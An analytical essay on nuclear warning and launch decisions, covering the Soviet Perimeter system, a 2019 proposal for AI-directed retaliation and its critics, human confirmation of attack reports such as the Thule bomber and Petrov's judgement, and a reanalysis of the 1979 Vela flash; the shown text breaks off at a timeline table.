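Blair gives the crew the smallest role. In his 1993 account, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is "totally automated". The equipment detects the break in communications and the explosions, then forms and sends the launch order. He still held this view in 2014, when he wrote that the "dead hand" automated retaliation. Some American intelligence analysts considered such a system unlikely but possible, according to a New York Times report carried by the Roanoke Times (1993).

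Blair's best physical evidence is a test on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. An SS-18 missile then launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both the rocket and the missile, which flew 40 minutes apart.

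The test showed that a launch order could reach a missile without help from the crew beside it, but not whether a person or a computer would give the order in a war. In the comments on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove Meets Reality* (2006), Podvig accused Blair of confusing these questions. The United States also had radio rockets, on six Minuteman missiles in Missouri, and nobody called those a doomsday machine. Blair explains that American launch officers read the order into a recorder before firing the rockets.

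Colonel Valery Yarynich knew Perimeter first-hand because the Soviet military had assigned him to perfect it. An article about him in West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic" and says it entered service in 1985. Podvig relies on Yarynich's 2003 book for the conditions that the reserve post had to check. Yarynich told the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) that the designers meant Perimeter partly as a "self-deterrent", a restraint on Soviet leaders. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

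*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, the best-known book on the subject, describing Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Beudot, who cites Hoffman's book, describes three duty officers on watch in a bunker, automatic detection of the attack, and then an order to fire the command rockets. The speed and automation may therefore apply mainly to what happened after the officers acted, though Hoffman's phrase on its own seems to support Blair.

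A 1985 Central Committee document is the strongest evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department that oversaw the military industry, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the leadership would activate in a crisis after notifying the enemy. Perimeter entered service that year, and Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if it had already done what he wanted. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in this mode.

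So Blair was probably wrong that the decision was automatic, though right about much of the machinery. The accounts still don't make clear how much freedom the crew had. Officers with orders to fire the rockets whenever all the conditions were met would carry out the launch but exercise little judgement. In 2006 Podvig said flatly that Perimeter had no automatic response. By 2025 he was more careful, writing that the operators' autonomy is unknown but that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

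Even less is public about Perimeter today. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) summarised Thompson's sources as saying that Perimeter was still operating. Lowther and McGiffin cite a later interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, described it as improved and functioning. Neither report explains what the improvements were or whether they changed the crew's role.

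### A proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed in 2019 that the United States consider an automated response system of its own. They argued that presidents had too little time to respond to stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

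Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the launch. They stress that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat". It would not need to lose contact with the president or detect a detonation first. Their "dead hand" is therefore closer to automated launch on warning.

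They propose the idea with some caution. They also discuss mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, a policy of pre-emption, and placing US missiles close to adversaries to push them into arms control. They concede that AI is "no panacea". A program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but it can't practice real nuclear war. They write that their main concern is the shrinking time for a decision, whichever solution the country chooses.

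Critics responded within weeks. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), the fullest reply, disputed both the problem and the proposed solution.

O'Brien thinks the threat is mostly old. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary warhead, but it is slower over long distances, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot get near STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. This last point is less reassuring than O'Brien suggests, since Harvey says the United States never adequately solved that problem. Automation would not solve it either, because a faster computer cannot assess a low-flying missile that the sensors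 have not detected.

O'Brien argues that an enemy would flood the sensors with misleading data before a war and attack the satellites and communications once it began. A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, while the data reaching a command system might be false. O'Brien also doubted in 2019 that software could handle ambiguous data as well as people do, but AI has improved enormously since then. The argument about the data holds up better, because no program can recover a signal that the enemy has destroyed, and a good enough forgery would fool both people and computers.

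Lowther and McGiffin's proposal also treats as one two problems that Perimeter kept separate, the loss of missiles and the loss of the people who give orders. Launching faster helps save the silo missiles but does little for the submarines at sea. Perimeter addressed the second problem, and on Yarynich's account it let leaders wait longer. A system that launches automatically when its sensors indicate an incoming attack takes that time away. Both kinds of system would be most dangerous in a crisis. Blair thought the risk of Perimeter launching by accident was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when leaders would also be most likely to activate it.

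O'Brien would let AI sort intelligence for decision-makers, and protect those people in simpler ways. He suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. He also suggests giving submarine captains a "letter of last resort", the sealed instructions that a British prime minister writes in case the government is destroyed. Before opening it, a captain would still have to establish that the country had been attacked.

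## The case for human confirmation

Supporters of human confirmation want a person to check an automatic report before a government acts on it. An optical sensor can detect a flash whose shape matches that of a nuclear detonation, but it takes a person to telephone the nearest town, find out whether anyone had announced a rocket launch, or recognize that a supposed attack makes no military sense.

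In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The radar was working properly. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of such incidents, calls readings of this kind "accurate but ambiguous data." Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. A call to the right office in Moscow might have helped them more than a better radar would have.

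Sometimes people can identify a false alarm by contacting the place it came from. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure (a bear, according to Phillips) climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sounded as the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. Staff at Volk Field contacted Duluth and learned of the error, and someone drove a car out to stop the aircraft as they started down the runway.

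People can also notice that a signal doesn't behave like an attack. On 5 October 1960, days after a new warning radar began operating at Thule in Greenland, the rising moon triggered the highest alarm level at NORAD. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study, the staff treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed. The moon had also taken 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, far longer than a missile would have taken.

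"Human confirmation" can mean an eyewitness reporting what is happening at the target, an operator judging whether sensor data show a real event, or a commander declaring whether an attack is in progress. Only the eyewitness has evidence that doesn't come from the sensors, so an operator's agreement with a machine provides less independent confirmation than it may seem to.

### The bomber over Thule

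In the early 1960s the US Air Force kept an eyewitness in the air above Thule, its most important warning radar. Thule was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radars facing the Soviet Union across the Arctic. The State Department's *Thule BMEWS Site* (1968), a secret telegram to the US ambassador in Copenhagen, explains that Thule covered the most logical approach route for Soviet missiles and most of the gap between the other two sites. An enemy therefore had a good reason to destroy it first. If Thule stopped transmitting, officers in the United States would have to decide whether a war had started or a cable had broken.

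The Air Force had a B-52 bomber circle near the base at Thule. If the link between Thule and NORAD failed, the crew would find out whether the Soviet Union had hit the base or the equipment had merely broken down. The mission was code-named Hard Head and later Butter Knife, according to the University of Toronto's archive record *Hard Head* (1962). Air Force Times' *The last flight of Hobo 28* describes a pattern like a figure eight, flown at 35,000 feet.

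The B-52 usually carried four hydrogen bombs and plans for striking the Soviet Union, although it needed neither to monitor the radar. The United States did not tell the Danish government about these flights, according to *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004). The day after one of the bombers crashed near the base in January 1968, the Air Force ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. A Thule monitor mission still existed in 1969, on a route outside Greenland's airspace. From 35,000 feet the horizon is about 370 kilometres away, so a crew offshore could still have seen a nuclear explosion at the base in clear weather.

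*How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) describes clean-up crews working in continuous darkness, with no sunrise until mid-February. For much of the winter, a bomber crew would have had trouble seeing whether the antennas were still standing. The crew would have easily recognized a nuclear flash but might have missed sabotage with ordinary explosives, so its radio was probably more useful than its view during those months.

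### Four minutes in November 1961

The arrangement had its best-known test on 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Fryklund (1962) reported it in the *Washington Star*, in *4-Minute Nightmare*, after the Pentagon had kept it secret for four months. At about 5 a.m., signal lights at Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, indicated that something had gone wrong with the BMEWS radars. Officers tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

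They could think of two explanations, an attack or an equipment fault, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for an attack, and had judged that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States and ensure its own destruction. An equipment fault seemed unlikely because so many duplicate circuits connected the sites that, in theory, they could not all fail at once. Without waiting to find out which explanation was right, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered the alert bombers to the runways with their engines running, but did not order them to take off.

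The lines came back after just over four minutes. Power let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and half of SAC's bombers were ready to go 12½ minutes after his first order.

The theory about the circuits was wrong because all the backup lines passed through the same point. Phillips places the fault at a relay station in Colorado where a motor had overheated, while Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), a blog's list of alerts, attributes it to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road. Further north, the system had more protection. Ray describes two separate routes from Thule, one by submarine cable and one by radio, though the radio route had become fully operational only ten weeks before the failure. Both routes ended in Colorado Springs, which passed the data on to Omaha, so neither could help SAC when the link between the two cities failed.

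How much the B-52 contributed is less clear. Phillips, following Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, writes that SAC reached a bomber orbiting near Thule, whose crew radioed the radar stations and reported that no attack had taken place. Disaster-Wise also mentions a check by short-wave radio. Fryklund mentions no aircraft and writes that the lines simply came back. Secrecy might explain the omission, since the National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”* confirms that the Thule watch was still secret in 1968. But none of these accounts gives the time of the crew's report, so it may have reached Omaha after the lines had come back and Omaha already knew there had been no attack.

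Phillips also writes in the list that SAC lost contact with three radar sites, including Fylingdales in England. That can't be right, because Fylingdales did not begin operating until September 1963. Fryklund's count of two stations fits Ray's dates for Thule and Clear, in Alaska. The mistake doesn't affect the main point that SAC had somebody to ask. It had no instrument that could have done the same job, since the automatic flash detectors at Thule and Clear entered service only in September 1962, according to NORAD.

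SAC also needed to know whether a bomb had hit the headquarters in Colorado Springs, which might have explained the dead lines. The bomber crew over Greenland could not see that, but an intact radar at Thule made such a strike much less likely, because an enemy would probably have wanted to destroy both.

Human error may also have added to the danger that night. A former technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base told Phillips that the order first arrived there as an "Alpha" alert, which would have sent bombers straight to their targets, and that a correction then reduced it to "Cocoa", which kept them on the runway. Fryklund's sources had assured him that bombers would turn back unless they received a further order, and that leaders would have at least two hours to check the alarm. The technician's story is one man's recollection many years later, but if it is true, someone had briefly removed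 that safeguard by mistake.

### Britain's volunteers and their machine

Britain organised human reporting on a much larger scale. The Royal Observer Corps, a mostly volunteer force, ran small underground monitoring posts across the country. After 1973 it had 25 groups, each with 30 to 40 posts. The corps worked for the United Kingdom Warning and Monitoring Organisation (UKWMO), which had to warn the public of an attack, confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and forecast the fallout.

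From 1968, the first confirmation was meant to come from AWDREY (Atomic Weapons Detection Recognition and Estimation of Yield), a machine installed at 13 of the corps's group headquarters. Its light-sensitive cells recorded the double flash of a nuclear explosion, and the time between the two peaks gave the bomb's yield. In good visibility its range was about 240 kilometres. A single unit could not tell a nuclear explosion from lightning, so UKWMO looked for simultaneous readings from at least two units, spaced far enough apart that one lightning strike should not trigger both. In the early phase of an operation, a spare observer also had to stand beside each display and watch constantly for the first readings.

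The posts worked more slowly. Each had a steel pipe leading down from the surface to a set of bellows and a dial, which showed the pressure of a passing blast wave (Subterranea Britannica's *Royal Observer Corps*). A pinhole camera stood above ground, with four holes, one for each point of the compass. The fireball would leave its image on photographic paper inside. IWM's training film *ROC Bomb Power Indicator and Ground Zero Indicator (part 1)* shows the crew of three reporting the pressure reading at once, waiting a minute, and then sending one member up to change the paper.

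At group headquarters, another team of three plotted the bearings from several posts on a map, found where they crossed, and used the pressure readings to calculate the bomb's power (Subterranea Britannica's *ROC Group Headquarters and the United Kingdom Warning & Monitoring Organisation*). A blast wave takes roughly 40 seconds to reach a post 15 kilometres away. With the minute's wait, the climb and the plotting added, a full position is unlikely to have been ready in less than three or four minutes.

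If the radars missed a weapon, the posts would report the explosion to UKWMO's sector headquarters at Preston and to the air defence operations centre at High Wycombe (*British Nuclear Warning System*). But the posts were least likely to be staffed during a surprise attack, whereas AWDREY ran all the time. The headquarters at York was to call in 60 volunteers at times of crisis, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Preparing for Nuclear War 1961-1991*. An empty post could not measure a blast, because the crew sealed the pipe with a plug when they left (*Royal Observer Corps*).

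The British therefore used AWDREY for the task that needed speed and constant attention. Once UKWMO's director or a deputy had confirmed a nuclear strike, staff ignored AWDREY for the rest of the attack and relied mainly on the posts, which could locate each later explosion near the ground. This division of labour seems sensible, at least for forecasting fallout, the posts' main purpose. It is less of a model for deciding whether to retaliate, because the volunteers at the posts contributed most after the director had accepted that the attack was real.

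The observers sat underground and read a dial, much as an operator reads a screen, so they were not quite eyewitnesses either. They added a safeguard, because hundreds of crews with simple instruments in different places were unlikely to make the same mistake. They could still lose contact. In another film at IWM, a wave from an explosion at sea destroys a post's telephone line, and one of the crew has to go out to repair it.

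### Operators who speak to each other

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning and nuclear detonations retains voice reporting, even though computers carry most of the data. If the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain fail, staff at the sensor sites read out their detections over a voice circuit in a fixed format called "voice tell". Hayes suspects that the "walkers" mentioned in the instruction are officers who go from console to console to compare reports, but the released text does not confirm this.

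The most detailed voice procedure covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas. The unit that first detects a launch opens a conference call, warns everyone to stand by, and names the country nearest the launch and the areas at risk. It then polls the others one by one. If someone does not answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard" and moves on. Staff at the Missile Warning Center decide whether the data are real, give a summary that includes the worst case, and poll the most important users again.

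The call lets people in different places question a report before they act on it. Silence on the line means little, because under the instruction, staff should expect no response from some users during real events. Those users may have left the call to do something more urgent.

The instruction also lists errors an operator might make: releasing a report of something that never happened, reporting one missile twice, or putting a missile in the wrong category. Failing to release a valid report counts as "mission failure". An operator who doubts a signal therefore has to weigh the risk of a false report against the risk of missing a real attack, and the term "mission failure" may push some operators towards reporting.

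In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, for example pressing the release button twice. A site commander may drop the second action in a crisis or war. Pressing a button twice guards more against accidental presses than against mistakes in judgement, so dropping the second press may matter little. But the rule allows commanders to relax a check when a false report could do the most harm.

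### What the commander has to declare

A commander at the top of this chain has to judge what the reports mean. NORAD's commander does this for North America, and STRATCOM's commander does it for attacks on US spacecraft and for nuclear explosions above the atmosphere.

The rule that commanders assess each detonation separately, whatever they decided before, guards against the risk that officers who believe a war has started may accept the next signal without much thought, even if lightning or a damaged sensor caused it. An explosion in another region might also be unrelated to the first attack. British practice with AWDREY was nearly the reverse, since its readings no longer mattered after the first confirmation. By then, however, the British were tracking fallout rather than deciding whether a war had begun.

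Assessing each explosion separately takes time, however. At one minute each, a commander would need nearly seven hours to assess 400 explosions. In a large attack, the rule can work as written only for the first few detonations, unless staff or computers do most of the assessing.

Hayes calls the instruction's reliance on "unambiguous" information "likely often misleading if not delusional". This objection matters most where human judgement is involved. If a commander will accept only an unambiguous report, an operator who is 70 per cent sure must either keep quiet or sound certain. Either way, the commander doesn't learn of the operator's doubt, which is a large part of what the operator was there to provide. A better report format would have operators state how confident they are and why.

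The record in a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, cited by Hayes, suggests that staff filtered ambiguous events fairly well. In the early 1980s, conferences to evaluate possible threats were four times as frequent as in the late 1970s, but only six events went on to the more serious stage, a threat assessment conference. Those officers had far fewer missiles to follow than officers do now. Staff at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado now see between six and twenty missiles in an uneventful shift, and in recent wars the number has reached hundreds in a day. As the numbers rise, it becomes harder to discuss each missile carefully.

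### Petrov's judgement

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the most famous operator to have rejected a warning. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at the command centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Phillips writes that the decision ruined the officer's career, but does not name him and gives the date as 23 September.

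Petrov said in later interviews that he judged the alarm false because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The alarm is usually attributed to sunlight reflected from high clouds. Soviet designers had tried to prevent such errors by having the satellites look towards the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space (PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*). Petrov's common sense therefore caught an error that the design was meant to prevent.

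A rough calculation shows why the number of missiles was such good evidence. Suppose that an officer first gives the alarm a 10 per cent chance of being real. Suppose also that one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all false alarms would look that small. The chance that the attack is real is then:

(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.002

That is about 1 in 450, but the result depends on what kind of attack the officer considers sensible. If the enemy would open with a handful of missiles one time in five, perhaps to kill the leadership or disable communications, the chance rises to 4 per cent, which is much too high to ignore. An enemy who knew that operators dismissed small attacks would also have a reason to begin with one.

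Petrov's case shows that an operator can use context to reject a convincing false warning. It can't show how often operators would do so, or whether the same habit of mind would lead them to dismiss a real attack. It also doesn't show that he prevented a war. Under the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before seeking a launch order, so others would probably have had time to find the mistake. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) proposes studying how people, organisations and information interact in real warnings, though it notes that there are few examples. Petrov's story seems more useful as a case for that kind of study than as proof that people are reliable.

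### Witnesses who are wrong, late or dead

Context can also make a false alarm more convincing. On the night of 5 November 1956, while Britain and France were attacking Egypt, American commanders received four reports: unidentified aircraft over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. Together they looked like the start of a Soviet intervention, and General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly worried that they might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes. Phillips lists the real causes as a flight of swans, a much smaller escort for Syria's president, a mechanical failure and a scheduled exercise.

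People, not a computer, put those reports together, and the crisis made the pattern plausible. The pilots at Volk Field made a similar inference in 1962. They knew there would be no practice alerts at that stage of the missile crisis, so when the klaxon sounded they believed a world war had begun. At Moorestown three days later, the radar operators raised the false alarm.

An enemy can also fake a human report. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA, was to signal an imminent Soviet attack by telephoning twice and blowing into the receiver without speaking. The CIA received that signal on 2 November 1962, eleven days after Soviet authorities arrested him.

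Even an honest witness may be too close to the explosion to survive and report it, so eyewitnesses are much better at disproving an attack than at confirming one. A reply from Thule in 1961 would have been strong evidence that the base had not been destroyed, but silence could have meant that everyone was dead, that the radio had failed, or that the operator was busy. A government that refused to retaliate until a witness at the target had confirmed the explosion would give its enemy a reason to kill the witnesses.

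It would be safer if a witness's report could stop a response but were not required to start it. In 1961 Power could move his bombers before seeking confirmation because they were still on the ground. A missile crew can also prepare to fire before confirmation, but a witness's report that nothing has happened comes too late once the missile has left the silo.

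## Can a detonation signal be wrong? The Vela flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979, an American satellite recorded what looked like a small nuclear explosion over the southern oceans, where there was no one to confirm it. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the signal probably had another cause. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017), the most detailed public reanalysis, concludes that it probably was a nuclear test. The incident is the best test on the public record of whether a satellite signal alone can prove a detonation.

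### What Vela 6911 recorded

The satellite, Vela 6911, went into orbit about 110,000 kilometres up in May 1969. It detected the flash at 00:53 Universal Time, or 8:53 p.m. at Patrick Air Force Base in Florida. Technicians there found the signal later that evening during a routine readout, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). Vela satellites had already detected 41 double flashes, 12 of them with Vela 6911, and later evidence had confirmed that every one was a nuclear explosion.

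Both of the satellite's bhangmeters triggered, one more sensitive than the other. Wright and De Geer report that the brightness fell to a minimum after 5 milliseconds and peaked again at 53. The approximation that Delmastro and Spriggs quote gives a yield of about 1.7 kilotons for a second peak at 53 milliseconds. Other features of the brightness curve gave roughly the same yield, which is hard to explain if the source was a random glint.

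The satellite was more than two years past its design life (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). Its sensor for the electromagnetic pulse had failed. From July 1972 until March 1978, a memory fault had also erased the second half of every bhangmeter record, everything after about 30 milliseconds. The fault then disappeared without repair. A third optical sensor, designed to locate flashes, needed a brighter signal and did not trigger. Analysts could therefore place the source only within a region about 4,800 kilometres across that included the tip of Africa and a small part of Antarctica.

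### The sensors that did not report

No other satellite confirmed the flash. Two other working Vela satellites didn't record it, and neither did two Defense Support Program satellites, which carried bhangmeters and could see part of the same region. A search of their infrared data also found nothing convincing. Henry Horak of Los Alamos suggested that the explosion was outside the satellites' view, or that cloud had dimmed the light too much for them to detect. Thick cloud did cover much of the area. If either explanation is right, the lack of detections is only weak evidence against an explosion.

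Seismic records showed nothing useful, and aircraft found no debris. New Zealand scientists thought they had found fallout in rainwater, but that turned out to be a false alarm. John Deutch, who was under secretary of energy in 1979, recalled in 2019 that a search of intercepted communications had also failed. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* records his view that the Air Force's several-day delay in sending aircraft was "chillingly bad".

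A voting rule that required two satellites to agree would have discarded this signal. That would have been the intended result if the flash was a meteoroid, but if it was a bomb, the rule would have hidden a real explosion from the operators, the kind of failure Nuño and Standley fear.

### Why the Ruina panel doubted the signal

The first experts to examine the data thought the flash was probably a bomb. The CIA consulted Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, Stephen Lukasik, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, and Richard Garwin, the physicist who had written about launch under attack. They found the signals "consistent with" a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere and estimated its yield at 1.5 to 2 kilotons. Garwin would have bet two to one on an explosion, but suggested that a larger group check whether natural events could have combined to produce the same signals.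 In late October Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed eight scientists to investigate, with Jack Ruina of MIT as chairman and Garwin as a member.

The panel's main doubt came from comparing the two bhangmeters. They were about 30 centimetres apart, which makes no difference to a flash 110,000 kilometres away, so each reading on the more sensitive one should have corresponded to a single reading on the other. The panel plotted one sensor's readings against the other's for 12 earlier explosions, and the points fell along a narrow path. The first pulse of the 1979 flash followed that path, but the second did not. A light source a few metres away could explain this, because each sensor would have had a different view of it.

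The panel therefore suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off some debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The first few fast particles would have produced the short pulse, and a slower cloud of debris would have produced the long one. The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred unexplained signals over the years, known as zoo events, and the panel thought this was probably another.

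*Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980), a memo to the CIA's director, gave three grounds for the panel's conclusion: there was no persuasive corroboration, some earlier non-nuclear signals had looked partly nuclear, and the mismatch had never appeared in a real explosion. The panel did not rule out a bomb. One member told *Science* that the panel had started at four to one in favour of an explosion and finished at four to one against.

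Press also took some comfort from the result. If the satellite's signal was wrong, he wrote, the satellite had "failed safe", because it had given a false alarm instead of missing a real explosion. He wanted thresholds kept low enough to allow occasional false alarms. That is sensible for policing a test ban, where a false alarm leads to some aircraft flights and a committee review. It would be dangerous in a detector whose signal is used to tell missile crews to fire, and the United States now uses one detection system for both purposes.

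### How an old satellite could distort the signal

Wright and De Geer trace the mismatch to background light recorded by the satellite. Once a Vela bhangmeter triggered, it stopped suppressing light from the sunlit Earth, so it recorded the flash plus any change in the background as the satellite rotated, which it did once every 64 seconds. On Vela 6911, that background was at least a hundred times brighter than the flash at its peak, so even a small drift could affect the reading.

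The drift normally became visible after about 100 milliseconds. In a satellite's record of a French test in July 1974, the two bhangmeters' readings also diverge, but only from about that time. When Vela 6911 was tested after the 1979 flash, the drift started at 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. The disputed second pulse peaked at 53 milliseconds, so an early drift could have distorted it.

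The panel's comparison with earlier explosions is also weaker than it looks. The panel cut off each of the 12 curves where the background drift began, which removed the part most likely to show a mismatch. And because of the memory fault, which the panel's report does not mention, Vela 6911 had not captured a full record of a confirmed explosion on both sensors since June 1972. Nobody could therefore compare the 1979 signal with a full record of an explosion from the same instruments at the same age.

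This is a good reason to distrust the mismatch as evidence of a nearby source. It doesn't prove that the background caused the mismatch, since nobody can reconstruct the exact background at that moment and subtract it. Late in its work, the panel considered stray reflections inside the instrument and thought them an unlikely cause.

### How likely a meteoroid was

A single meteoroid passing the satellite would have moved much too fast to produce the light curve, which requires an object travelling at less than 10 metres a second. Meteoroids at that height travel at 800 or more. A 1980 study by SRI International, a research contractor, estimated that two meteoroids, one for each pulse, would produce such a signal about once in a billion years. Another contractor, Mission Research, considered whether one chip of debris from the satellite could have caused the signal and found this "conceivable,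 but so improbable as to stress reason".

The panel had proposed a cloud of debris, which is harder to rule out. Wright and De Geer argue against it based on the satellite's shape. The satellite had 26 faces, 24 of them covered in solar panels, and only the six solar panels next to the sensors could have sent debris promptly into the sensors' view. Solar panels are brittle, and a fast impact on brittle material throws most of the debris straight out from the surface, in this case away from the sensors. But nobody has published a full simulation of the collision, so the argument makes the debris explanation look unlikely without ruling it out.

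They also calculate how unusual the flash would be as a zoo event, and here their arithmetic seems to go wrong. Of 83 such events, 39 were about as dim as the 1979 flash or dimmer, and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If the two features are independent, the chance of finding both in one event is:

(39/83) × (3/83) = 0.017

A probability of 0.017 is one event in 59. At the recorded rate of 83 events in 22.8 years of sensor operation, such an event would occur about every 16 years. Wright and De Geer give one in 5,000 events, or almost 1,400 years, apparently because they divided the size of the whole sample by 0.017. On these two features alone, the flash would not be a remarkable zoo event.

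The better evidence that the flash was nuclear is the shape of its light curve. Before 1979, only one signal known not to be nuclear had combined several pulses with a bomb-like rise to the first peak, and analysts could explain that one. Richard Muller, the panel's youngest member, disputed this in 2019, saying that signals with two humps were common. De Geer replied that there had been no other true double pulse without an explosion. Very few zoo events have been published with the readings of both bhangmeters, so outsiders can't check who is right. Those readings are probably the most useful thing the government could still release about the optical signal.

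### Sound waves and sheep

The other evidence for a bomb came from the sea and from Australian farms. In a companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) use both to argue that a low-yield test is a plausible explanation.

The Naval Research Laboratory examined recordings from hydrophones (underwater microphones) and concluded that a sound had come from near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (Garwin, 2019) reproduces some details from the companion paper. Three hydrophones picked up the signal at times consistent with the flash. The signal lasted between 8 and 32 seconds, and in a narrow band around 12.5 hertz it was more than 22 decibels above the noise, or at least 150 times as powerful. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency said such signals were "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment".

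The laboratory sent its 300-page report to the White House on 30 June 1980, after the panel had finished its own. The laboratory's director, Alan Berman, briefed the panel that December, and Muller remembers a supplementary panel report in early 1981. The laboratory's report and the supplementary one were still classified when Cohen and Burr wrote in 2020, although the Navy seemed to have found the laboratory's report and had begun a review. Garwin wrote that if he could read the laboratory's report he "might well recognize" the event as a nuclear explosion, but that he could not do so from a narrative. His caution seems right, because although the acoustic evidence may be the strongest, the public has only summaries of it by people who already believed it.

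Van Middlesworth, a scientist who collected sheep thyroids from around the world, found iodine-131 in some from animals that had grazed in south-eastern Australia and were slaughtered in October and November 1979. Iodine-131 is a fission product that loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so none could have survived from China's atmospheric test of December 1978, some forty half-lives earlier. Wolfgang Panofsky, a panel member, dismissed the finding because he had seen an unshielded detector in the laboratory. De Geer and Wright reply that he had looked at the wrong detector, and that the one used for thyroids sat behind four inches of lead. The iodine could still have come from another source, and it cannot show where or exactly when an explosion took place.

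Some of the remaining evidence is much weaker. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere that morning, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put the odds of a coincidence at no more than 1 in 50. But investigators were also searching weather satellites, auroras, tree leaves and many other sources. If they checked 50 independent sources, each with a 1-in-50 chance of showing something odd, the chance of finding at least one oddity would be 64 per cent. The Naval Research Laboratory itself did not think the ripple was related to the flash. In 2022 V. B. Kashkin and two colleagues reported a trace of a shock wave in the ozone layer, based on data that a NASA satellite collected 17 minutes after the flash. This finding deserves the same caution until someone shows how often such traces appear on ordinary days.

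### What officials wanted to hear

The finding mattered a great deal to the Carter administration because Israel and South Africa were the main suspects. Carter had brokered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and a confirmed Israeli test would have raised the question of sanctions. Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff member, recalled a State Department official warning him that his reputation "would be destroyed" if he kept calling the flash a test.

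Varona called the panel's report a "whitewash". Jerry Mullins, a former weapons-laboratory analyst, remembered Ruina saying in 1985 that the panel's job was to see whether there was "any other explanation than a nuclear explosion". Muller objected that this did not represent the rest of the committee, and Garwin insisted that he and the members he knew well would have resigned before slanting their findings.

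Both sides could be telling the truth. Press had limited the panel to technical questions, so its members did not have to consider which governments had a motive. John Despres, a CIA officer at the time, thought nobody needed to apply pressure, because the evidence could not meet the standard of proof for acting anyway. The laboratories on the other side also had an interest in the outcome, since they had designed the sensors and would not have wanted to find that a speck of dust could fool them.

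Experts reached very different conclusions about whether the flash was a nuclear test. The CIA put the probability at "90% plus", while Muller thought it "as close to zero as it gets". Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb, a month after the panel had tentatively reached the opposite view. When former officials and scientists met in 2019, many still believed the flash was a test, some said "not proven" and a few thought it was not a test.

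### When each piece of evidence arrived

| Time after the flash | What became available |
|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | The light reaches Vela 6911 |
| Within about 3 hours | Technicians read out the signal |
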